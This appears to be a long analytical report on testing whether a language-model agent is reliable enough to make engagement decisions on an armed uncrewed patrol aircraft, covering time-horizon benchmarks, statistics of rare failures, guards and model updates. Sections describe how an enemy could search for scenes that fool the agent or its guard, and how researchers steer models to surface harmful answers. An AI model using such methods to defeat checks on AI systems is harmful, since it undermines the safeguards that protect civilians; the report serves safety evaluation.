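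In all these figures, a minute of an operator's time counts the same as a minute of a programmer's. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested whether horizons were similar outside the original software suite. For benchmarks with published scores, METR estimated how long the tasks take people and calculated the horizons that would produce those scores.

| Domain | 50 percent horizon in 2025 | Growth |
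|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by sight or through web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

Driving is the closest of these to controlling an aircraft, and it improved the most slowly. At Tesla's pace, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years, compared with one year at the latest pace for software. METR points out that self-driving already has a usable measure, the mean time between failures, which needs no conversion from human working time. The same measure could apply to an uncrewed aircraft, for failures that can happen at any moment. Tesla's software is not a language-model agent, though, so its pace is only a loose guide.

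The next table shows how a gap like the one for computer use would affect the example agent. The log-logistic curve keeps the same shape, but the 40-hour horizon is shorter.

| How the engineer counts the patrol | 40-hour horizon | 40 times shorter (1 hour) | 100 times shorter (24 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task of six hours | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| One task of 20 minutes | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
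| 240 separate tasks of five seconds | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

An engineer shouldn't apply the 2025 ratios to current models. Part of the gap had a narrow cause. OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Results from Kelly and colleagues show that models have also become much better at reading images. The comparison is still a useful warning that one weak skill, such as aiming a pointer, can shorten a model's horizon many times over even when its reasoning stays the same.

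In some domains the time horizon isn't a sensible measure. METR found that a video's length is only weakly related to how hard it is for a model to answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7 percent on videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Most of a long video has nothing to do with the question, and the same is true of most of a patrol's camera footage. METR considers horizons meaningless when doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28 percent for most models. For the example agent, the increase is 52 percent on software tasks. Before using a horizon to describe patrols, a program could check whether failure becomes more likely with length in simulated ones.

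In January 2026, METR repeated the 40-to-100-fold gap and added a physical task, making coffee in a real kitchen, for which it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at only about two minutes. The estimate is very rough because it comes from one session, in which the model made three mistakes that needed a person's help on a job that takes someone experienced about seven minutes.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can score, but this kind of training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. For example, it may take days to establish whether a distant ship was a legitimate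 target, and the answer may never be known.

### How often agents succeed at work

Scores can drop even when the domain stays the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The example agent's log-logistic curve predicts higher rates, about 83 percent on three-hour tasks and 76 percent on six-hour ones.

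OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If they learned which tasks agents do well and stopped assigning the others, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff interviewed for the report still criticized the agents' research judgment.

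A curve fitted to these figures also suggests that high reliability improved much less than average success. If each band is treated as a single task length (its geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours), a log-logistic curve gives a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two rounded numbers per month, and it extrapolates to tasks shorter than either band. But the result is consistent with agents getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

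Success rates also varied with the kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79 percent of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, and in 25 percent when they wrote the code that runs finished models. Monitoring is more like a patrol than writing code is, but 79 percent is still below the patrol's required reliability of 0.90.

The 75 percent of tasks outside the 25 percent figure includes some that an agent finished with a person's help, so Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, goes too far in calling it a failure rate. Such help is common on hard jobs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier OpenAI study needed at least one intervention. A patrol agent could also radio its operator for help, so the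 unassisted rate may understate what the aircraft can do while the link works, but it is the right figure for when the link is down.

### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Naam argues from the same OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam calculates that the benchmark horizon for the same models is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon. That puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above.

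Naam blames benchmark design. A computer must be able to mark each task as a success or failure, so the tasks are tidier than real work. METR largely agrees. It expects all benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because developers can easily train models on anything that is easy to score. But METR said in 2025 that it didn't know how large the difference was, or whether models improve at the same rate on benchmarks and real work.

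Naam's addendum addresses three objections. One is that the benchmark figure is a time horizon extrapolated from ECI, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. This is a serious weakness, because METR considers even its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. An error in the extrapolation could account for part of the gap.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. This could explain some of the 133-fold figure, which uses the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold figure, which compares benchmark and workplace results for the same models.

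The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, which would lower the workplace score without showing any weakness in the model. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, fitting the same rough curve to the rest would raise the 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to 44. Impossible tasks would then explain less than a threefold difference.

A real gap therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. If the example agent's horizons were 33 times shorter on a patrol than on METR's tasks, its chance of success on the 20-minute count would fall from 0.95 to 0.69. The gap might be smaller for a patrol than for office work, because a patrol's orders specify the area, the route and the permitted targets, while a researcher's request can be vague. It might instead be larger, because bad weather and broken sensors can disrupt a patrol in ways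 that programming tasks don't test.

### Language models in control of robots and drones

Tests on mobile robots avoid some of these conversions. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner on tasks involved in delivering butter in an office. One task was a complete delivery, which the robot had to finish within 15 minutes. The best model averaged 40 percent across the tasks, compared with 95 percent for people. The models struggled most with planning multi-step movements and with social cues, such as waiting until a person had taken the butter.

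*FlySearch* (2025), by Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, tests a task closer to the patrol. A model looks at pictures from a simulated drone and chooses where to fly next to find an object on the ground. The best models at the time could not reliably complete even the simplest searches, and they fell further behind people as the searches got harder. The causes of failure included misreading images, misunderstanding the situation and planning badly. Extra training fixed some of these failures.

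Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current agent would do. The test conditions also differ greatly from those of a mission. A 15-minute delivery is one twenty-fourth of the patrol's length. The vacuum cleaner worked indoors, where a wrong turn wastes a little time, and the simulated drone could not run out of fuel at sea. Neither machine carried a weapon, so neither study provides evidence about wrong engagements. The models also controlled every movement, whereas a patrol aircraft would leave steering to an ordinary autopilot, which removes many of the small spatial errors that lowered the models' scores in these tests.

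The studies are more useful as a list of failures to check for. An engineer could build simulated patrols that provoke these failures, such as losing track of position or acting before a person has given confirmation.

### Why an opponent changes the failure rate

Every failure rate in the conversion so far is an average over situations that nobody chose in order to fool the agent. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, and tries to make them equally fair to models and people. An enemy would look for the situations that such a benchmark misses and use them repeatedly.

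Suppose that a share a of engagement decisions involve an enemy's trick, which works with probability q, and that the agent errs with probability p on the rest. Its overall error rate is

(1 − a)p + aq

The patrol can have at most one error in two million engagement decisions. If the trick works half the time, it can appear in at most one engagement decision in a million, even if the agent makes no other mistakes. An enemy who knew the trick would use it far more often than that. A guard that stopped 99 percent of the resulting attacks would raise the limit to one decision in 10,000, but an enemy could look for a trick that fooled the guard too.

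Finding a scene that fools the agent may not be difficult. If one scene in 10,000 does so, an enemy who tries 30,000 random scenes on a copy of the agent has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the agent uses a commercial model, the enemy may be able to buy access to it and run those trials privately. The enemy can also search more cleverly by starting from a scene the agent handles poorly and changing it a little at a time.

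For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against a very strong version of KataGo, though it did not play Go well. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. People could learn the trick and beat strong Go programs without a computer's help. A record of games against ordinary opponents, however long, would not have revealed the weakness.

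Go is unusually favorable to an attacker, who can play millions of games against an exact copy of the target. An enemy at sea has fewer chances to experiment, and a weapons program can keep its agent's prompts and sensor processing secret. But a trick that works against one aircraft would probably work against the whole fleet, since every aircraft runs the same model, and one success would show the enemy that the trick works.

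Enemy deception can affect different requirements. A warship disguised as a fishing boat makes the agent miss a target, which counts against mission completion. An enemy who makes a fishing boat look like a warship, or places a transmitter on a ferry, is trying to cause a wrong engagement. Failures under Directive 3000.09 include those caused by enemy action, so a program has to count both kinds. The error rate on ordinary scenes is therefore a best case, and the program needs a separate estimate for scenes that a determined opponent has designed.

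### Are language models fit for use in weapons?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026, during the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon, that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but that leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic's objection concerns the current state of the technology, so better evidence could in principle remove it. Amodei did not say what failure rate would be acceptable.

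The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same month that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. The two sides could therefore have agreed that an agent shouldn't yet attack on its own while disagreeing about who should decide that.

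Each side has a point. The supplier knows how its model fails and may be the first to notice that a new version has become worse at something. The department knows what the weapon is for, what other safeguards it has and what would happen without it. Under the department's own standards, its officials also accept the remaining risk. The patrol aircraft's designer has to deal with both sides. A contract that forbids fully autonomous attacks rules out some designs regardless of the agent's measured failure rate, and permission for all lawful uses doesn't show that a design is safe.

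Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, would go much further than Anthropic. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings argues that governments should not let generative AI, which includes language models, control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. Cummings's reason is that the models make too many mistakes, often with complete confidence, to be trusted where people could die.

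A ban that broad would probably cover an agent that only recommends targets to an operator, and there is a good reason to include it: the operator may approve the agent's mistakes. The argument is weaker where an independent device can stop the weapon, or where the agent plans the route and has no influence on targeting. Error rates on ordinary tasks have also fallen since 2025, but that doesn't answer Cummings, because those rates don't show how often a model makes a rare and fatal mistake, especially when an enemy is trying to cause one.

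Supporters of autonomous weapons often compare them with people instead of with a fixed standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin did so before language-model agents existed, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire when a soldier might shoot first, and it doesn't act out of fear or anger. Arkin concluded that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

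Part of that argument applies directly to the patrol. An aircraft with no crew can fly lower for a second look at a doubtful ship, and its own side risks losing only the aircraft. But a remotely piloted aircraft has the same advantage and leaves the decision to a person. Judging whether the agent would decide better than a remote pilot requires error rates for both, and there are no good figures for either on this kind of decision.

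## Testing whether an agent meets the requirement

A converted benchmark score is only a prediction of how the agent will perform on patrol, so a program has to check it by running patrols, in simulation or at sea. One aircraft flying daily could check the completion requirement in about a month. Checking the limit on wrong attacks the same way would take more patrols than the program's whole fleet will ever fly.

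### How many patrols a test needs

If each patrol fails independently with probability p, the chance of n patrols in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails one patrol in ten would complete 29 in a row only 4.7 percent of the time. After 29 patrols without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the agent completes at least 90 percent of patrols. The confidence level means that an agent with a true rate below 90 percent would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this agent's true rate is at least 90 percent.

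For a confidence level C, the number of clean trials is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 percent confidence and a small p, this is close to 3/p. Allowing some failures makes the test longer.

| Failures allowed | Patrols needed to show 0.90 completion | Patrols needed to show one wrong attack in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 46 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 61 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 76 | 7.8 million |

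The shortest test also rejects many good agents. An agent that completes 99 percent of patrols has a 75 percent chance of completing 29 out of 29, but a 92 percent chance of failing at most once in 46. The program has to choose between these tests before testing starts. If it plans for 29 patrols and extends the test to 46 after a single failure, an agent that completes exactly 90 percent of patrols has a 7.2 percent chance of passing, more than the 5 percent the program would claim.

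Three million patrols of six hours each take 18 million flight hours. Counting engagement decisions instead doesn't shorten the test, because at two decisions per patrol, six million clean decisions still take three million patrols. The fleet of 100 aircraft would fly only 200,000 patrols before wearing out, at 2,000 per aircraft. If none of those ended in a wrong attack, the program could claim a rate of at most one wrong attack in about 67,000 patrols.

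### The classic arguments against relying on tests

Software engineers reached similar conclusions decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this limit would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years, and test budgets for such expensive systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

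Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't save enough time. In one experiment that the two NASA researchers analyzed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They extrapolated from this trend that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

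Kalra and Paddock did the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car was no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test for those.

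Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a perfect test. If the observer knew nothing about the system beforehand and has seen no failure for a time t₀, the chance that it also survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 29 clean patrols there is an even chance that the next 29 will be clean, and after 200,000 there is an even chance of another 200,000. The result depends on how ignorance is represented, and the two researchers accept that people could quibble with their choice. But no such quibble would close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the test and the requirement.

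### What has changed since 1993

These arguments depend partly on how long testing takes, and testing an AI agent takes much less time than testing the systems of the 1990s. Butler and Finelli described an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 16 days. They set the exception aside because flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second and slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

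The patrol agent fits the exception well. It makes only two engagement decisions in six hours, and an evaluator can run as many copies as the computing budget allows. If a simulated engagement decision takes 30 seconds, 1,000 copies can make six million decisions in about two days. The patrol's limit of one wrong attack in six million flight hours is also looser than the limit in the NASA calculation. It falls just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable, which begins at one failure in ten million hours.

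At least in simulation, the choice of scenes is now a bigger obstacle than the number of trials. Six million pictures of the same hundred boats amount to far fewer than six million independent trials. The simulated scenes also have to include those in which the agent would fail at sea. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it from tests in a different one. A person or program also has to score every answer almost perfectly.

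In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory was more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also argued that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A patrol agent with a good guard could be a case where reliability can be quantified. If the guard loosens the agent's requirement to one error in 20,000 engagement decisions, the test needs about 60,000 decisions without an error, and a program could plausibly build that many varied scenes.

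### Adding evidence from before the test

A weapons program usually has evidence about an agent's reliability before the test begins, from earlier simulations, an analysis of the design and perhaps a line-by-line check of an interlock. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with test results, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An assessor who picks a distribution for convenience may make the estimate too optimistic without noticing.

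Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let the assessor state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. They then search all the prior distributions that agree with this statement for the one that gives the least favorable answer. If the test is clean, the worst case is that the system either only just meets the goal or only just misses the required limit p. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

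θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the driving example, an assessor who is already 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million, while one who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million. The next table applies the formula to the patrol, with a goal of one wrong attack in 100 million patrols, which is again 100 times better than the limit.

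| Confidence in the goal before the test | Clean patrols needed for 95 percent confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.2 million |
| 50 percent | 3.0 million |
| 90 percent | 755,000 |
| 94 percent | 195,000 |
| 95 percent | None |

Testers who can fly only 30,000 patrols must be 94.9 percent confident that the agent meets the requirement before they start, so nearly all of their final confidence would come from the prior evidence.

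Neither a benchmark curve nor a developer's record can justify that much confidence in an agent, and it is hard to see what could. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all five of a developer's earlier products met a requirement, the chance that the next one does is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86 percent. Nor could anybody know that five earlier agents had met a limit of one in a million. Zhao and colleagues look instead to simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. On the patrol, that would mean evidence about an interlock, which may justify strong confidence in the weapon without any confidence in the agent.

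The method also requires much more testing after failures. To support a claim that cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, the classical test in the RAND report needed about 5 billion miles. With 43 deaths, roughly the number expected over that distance, the conservative method needed 79 billion miles, even for an assessor who started out 90 percent confident.

All these calculations treat trials as independent, but patrols in the same week share the same weather and shipping. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to trials that may influence one another. With this extension, consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

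Careless records can also make the test result misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. It can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. If the log doesn't separate these two kinds of failure, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A patrol log should likewise separate missed targets from wrong attacks. When an operator or a guard stops an attack, the testers must also work out whether it would have been wrong, because they can't tell from the harmless outcome.

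### Waymo's evidence from service

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the safety of self-driving cars by test driving before release. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has since collected evidence in service. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Its Waymo safety data page gives similar comparisons for rarer crashes. The company publishes the differences and percentages, which imply roughly these counts:

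| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82 percent |
| Any airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent |

The company did these analyses itself, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

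Service records can thus answer questions that seemed unanswerable before release, as long as the failures are common enough to count. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo included only outcomes for which it had enough mileage for statistical tests. Deaths alone are still hard to assess. At the national rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. By that report's method, Waymo would have needed 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse, so even a perfect record would still be slightly too short.

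At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving. The patrol needs 18 million flight hours.

### What a weapon lacks

A robotaxi meets pedestrians and cyclists every day, so its ordinary work supplies the evidence needed to test it. An armed patrol in peacetime may go for years without a real decision about whether to attack. A program can gather some of the evidence by having the agent make recommendations on routine patrols while a crew stays in charge and the weapon stays locked. This would show how the agent handles real ships, weather and broken sensors, but would provide little evidence of how it handles ships that are trying to deceive it.

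Driving conditions also change slowly, and Waymo could add one city at a time and watch for trouble. A war can change the whole environment overnight, and the enemy will deliberately present the agent with whatever it handles worst. A clean peacetime record is therefore evidence only of how the agent performs in peacetime. Under the conservative method, moving the agent to a war is like moving a car to a new city about which the assessor has very little confidence.

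A weapon's mistakes are also harder to count than car crashes, which leave damage and usually a report. If an aircraft sinks a boat at night, the program's staff may never learn who was on it, and an undiscovered error makes the record look better than it is.

### Why a model update restarts the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. If a program has collected 100,000 clean patrols and its supplier then releases a better language model, those patrols can't support a claim about the new model. Even a small repair is risky, because there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

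If a program updates its model often, no version flies enough patrols to show that it meets the limit. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly one patrol a day and the program replaces the model every six months. Each version then collects about 18,000 patrols. Even with no wrong attacks, that record would only support a claim that the rate is no higher than about one wrong attack in 6,000 patrols, which is more than 160 times the limit.

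Throwing away all the old evidence may be too strict if there is good reason to think the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of that evidence an assessor can keep. In their example, the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. The table converts their calculation to the patrol example, in which the old agent has flown 755,000 clean patrols.

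| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles the new car needs | Clean patrols the new agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | None | None |
| 99 percent | 19 million | About 200,000 |
| 80 percent | 170 million | About 1.9 million |

A doubt of 1 percent requires as many test patrols as the fleet will fly in its life. At 80 percent, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor started with strong evidence about the old version but has only a weaker belief about how the two compare.

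A new model can be more accurate on average and still make a new kind of mistake, so 99 percent confidence would be difficult to defend. A program should at least have a contract that stops the supplier from changing the model without notice. Evidence about a position interlock still holds after an update, since the interlock works the same way whatever the agent does, but evidence about a guard that judges images does not fully hold, because the new agent may make errors that the guard is worse at catching.

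### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

An evaluator who can't wait for rare failures can try to predict them from near misses. An agent that gets a scene right on one attempt may still make a wrong attack once in 1,000 attempts at the same scene. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method based on such hidden probabilities.

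One study measured, for each of several hundred queries, the probability that a model would give a harmful answer. It then converted each of the ten highest probabilities, p, to −ln(−ln p). On this scale, the highest value tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a line fitted to the ten values could be extended to estimate the highest value among many more queries. Most of the tests concerned instructions for making dangerous substances.

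Forecasts of the worst among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes in that test, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Underestimates matter most here because they would lead a program to accept a dangerous agent.

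For the patrol, an evaluator could run each of 2,000 engagement scenes many times and extend the line to two million scenes. That thousandfold extrapolation is the largest that Jones and colleagues tested. Even a tenfold error in the forecast is serious for a weapon. An agent forecast to make one wrong attack in two million decisions might make one in 200,000. The program also needs to know more than how the agent does in the worst scene. For the chance of at least one harmful answer among many queries, forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20.

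The method assumes that the test scenes and real scenes come from the same source, and that the ten worst test scenes are already typical of the extreme cases. If the sample contains no ferry with a faulty transmitter, the line will not reflect how the agent treats one.

### Steering a simulation towards failures

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make failures more common in the simulation than in real use and then adjust the result to account for this. Suppose that the agent makes wrong attacks only in thick fog, and that fog covers one patrol in 1,000. If an evaluator simulates 10,000 patrols, all in fog, and sees ten wrong attacks, the failure rate in fog is about one in 1,000. Multiplying that rate by the one-in-1,000 chance of fog gives an estimate of one wrong attack per million patrols, using 10,000 runs instead of millions.

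The correction is accurate only if the evaluator knows which conditions make the agent fail and how often they occur. If fog actually covers one patrol in 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. If the agent also fails in the glare of a low sun, the evaluator will miss those failures. Engineers have used importance sampling to test whole self-driving systems, but Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified prior beliefs.

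An evaluator can also steer the agent instead of changing the weather. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed that trying each query only once can miss harmful answers. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent.

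To avoid sampling so much, they altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each harmful answer x by

(probability that the original model gives x) / (probability that the altered model gives x)

and averaged over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero. This gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

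For the patrol, the equivalent would be an agent altered in the laboratory to fire too readily. The altered agent must be able to make every mistake that the real one can, or the estimate will be too low. The evaluator also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a commercial supplier may not give. Each estimate applies only to one exact input. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one image of a fishing boat can't be assumed to hold for another.

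### How simulator error limits both methods

Forecasting and steering both reduce the number of runs needed, but neither corrects errors in how the simulator models the sea. Suppose one patrol in 10,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as an unusual reflection off wet decks, and the agent makes a wrong attack in a tenth of those patrols. This adds one wrong attack per 100,000 patrols, which is ten times the limit. Running more simulations would not reveal these extra attacks.

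Only real flights can reveal such gaps, and the trial-number formula applies to them too. To be 95 percent confident that important differences between the simulator and reality affect fewer than one patrol in 10,000, a program would have to compare about 30,000 real patrols with the simulator and find no such difference in any of them. A simulator can therefore show that an agent is too dangerous, for example because it attacks fishing boats in realistic scenes, much more easily than it can show that the agent is safe enough.

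### What the Pentagon asks of testers

US policy describes the kind of testing an autonomous weapon needs but lets each program decide how much to do. A program could run 30 trials or 30,000 and still meet the wording of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

One of the directive's requirements, a search for unexpected behavior, is fairly practical despite the limits of statistics. Testers will learn more about an agent's weaknesses from 1,000 difficult scenes than from 1,000 typical ones. But the difficult scenes can't be used in the trial-number formula, which requires a sample that resembles real patrols. A program should therefore run two sets of tests, one to find failures and one to estimate how often they happen, and keep the results separate.

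The presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for standard testing methods, which were due in early October. A useful standard would specify how many trials are needed to support a claim, how to treat correlated runs and how much old evidence still counts after an update.

### Deciding what to do with the agent

Before the test, the program should fix the model version, the prompts, the sensors and the guards, and write down how many trials it will run and what counts as a failure. It can then test completion on 46 real patrols, allowing one failure. If the agent fails more than once, the program can narrow the mission, for example to shorter patrols in good weather, and test again with new patrols. It shouldn't repeat the same test until the agent passes, because an agent with a true completion rate of exactly 0.90 would have about a 14 percent chance of passing at least once in three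 attempts.

For wrong attacks, the program should compare the limit with the highest rate that is plausible given its test results, instead of the observed rate. Suppose the agent makes 12 wrong attacks in 10,000 varied simulated scenes. The observed rate is one in 833, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as one in 514. With two engagement decisions per patrol, the higher rate would mean one wrong attack in about 260 patrols, so the program can't accept this agent as it is.

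The program's next option is to add a guard. If the guard stopped all 12 wrong attacks, that would be limited evidence of its reliability, because a guard that misses 22 percent of errors would do the same about one time in 20. To show that the guard misses at most 1 percent, the program would need to see it stop 299 wrong attacks in a row, which would take about 250,000 scenes at this agent's error rate. The errors must come from the agent itself, because a guard may be much better at catching artificial ones. The program can then multiply the agent's error rate by the guard's miss rate without assuming that the agent and the guard fail independently.

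| What the program has shown | Highest plausible rate of wrong attacks | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, 12 errors in 10,000 scenes | 1 in 260 patrols | 3,900 times too high |
| Guard stopped all 12 errors | 1 in 1,160 patrols | 860 times too high |
| Guard stopped all 299 errors in 250,000 scenes | 1 in 38,000 patrols | 26 times too high |
| The same, with the weapon unlocked on one patrol in 30 | 1 in 1.1 million patrols | Within the limit |

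Where the table combines an agent's rate with a guard's, the overall confidence could be as low as 90 percent, because each estimate has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Testing each at 97.5 percent confidence would bring the overall confidence back to at least 95 percent but take more scenes.

The last row shows the effect of narrowing the mission. If a commander unlocks the weapon on only one patrol in 30, there are 30 times fewer chances of a wrong attack. Each armed patrol would be as risky as before, though, so the program must disclose that its limit is an average over all patrols. Unlocking the weapon only in areas without civilian ships is better because it also makes each armed patrol safer. In either case, the simulator has to be accurate enough for the figures to hold at sea.

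If the mission needs a weapon on every patrol in crowded waters, the program in this example should not let the agent make engagement decisions. The agent could still fly the aircraft and search for ships, but with no means of releasing a weapon. An official with the authority to accept a higher risk may overrule the program, and should then see the figure of one in 38,000 patrols and the assumptions behind it.
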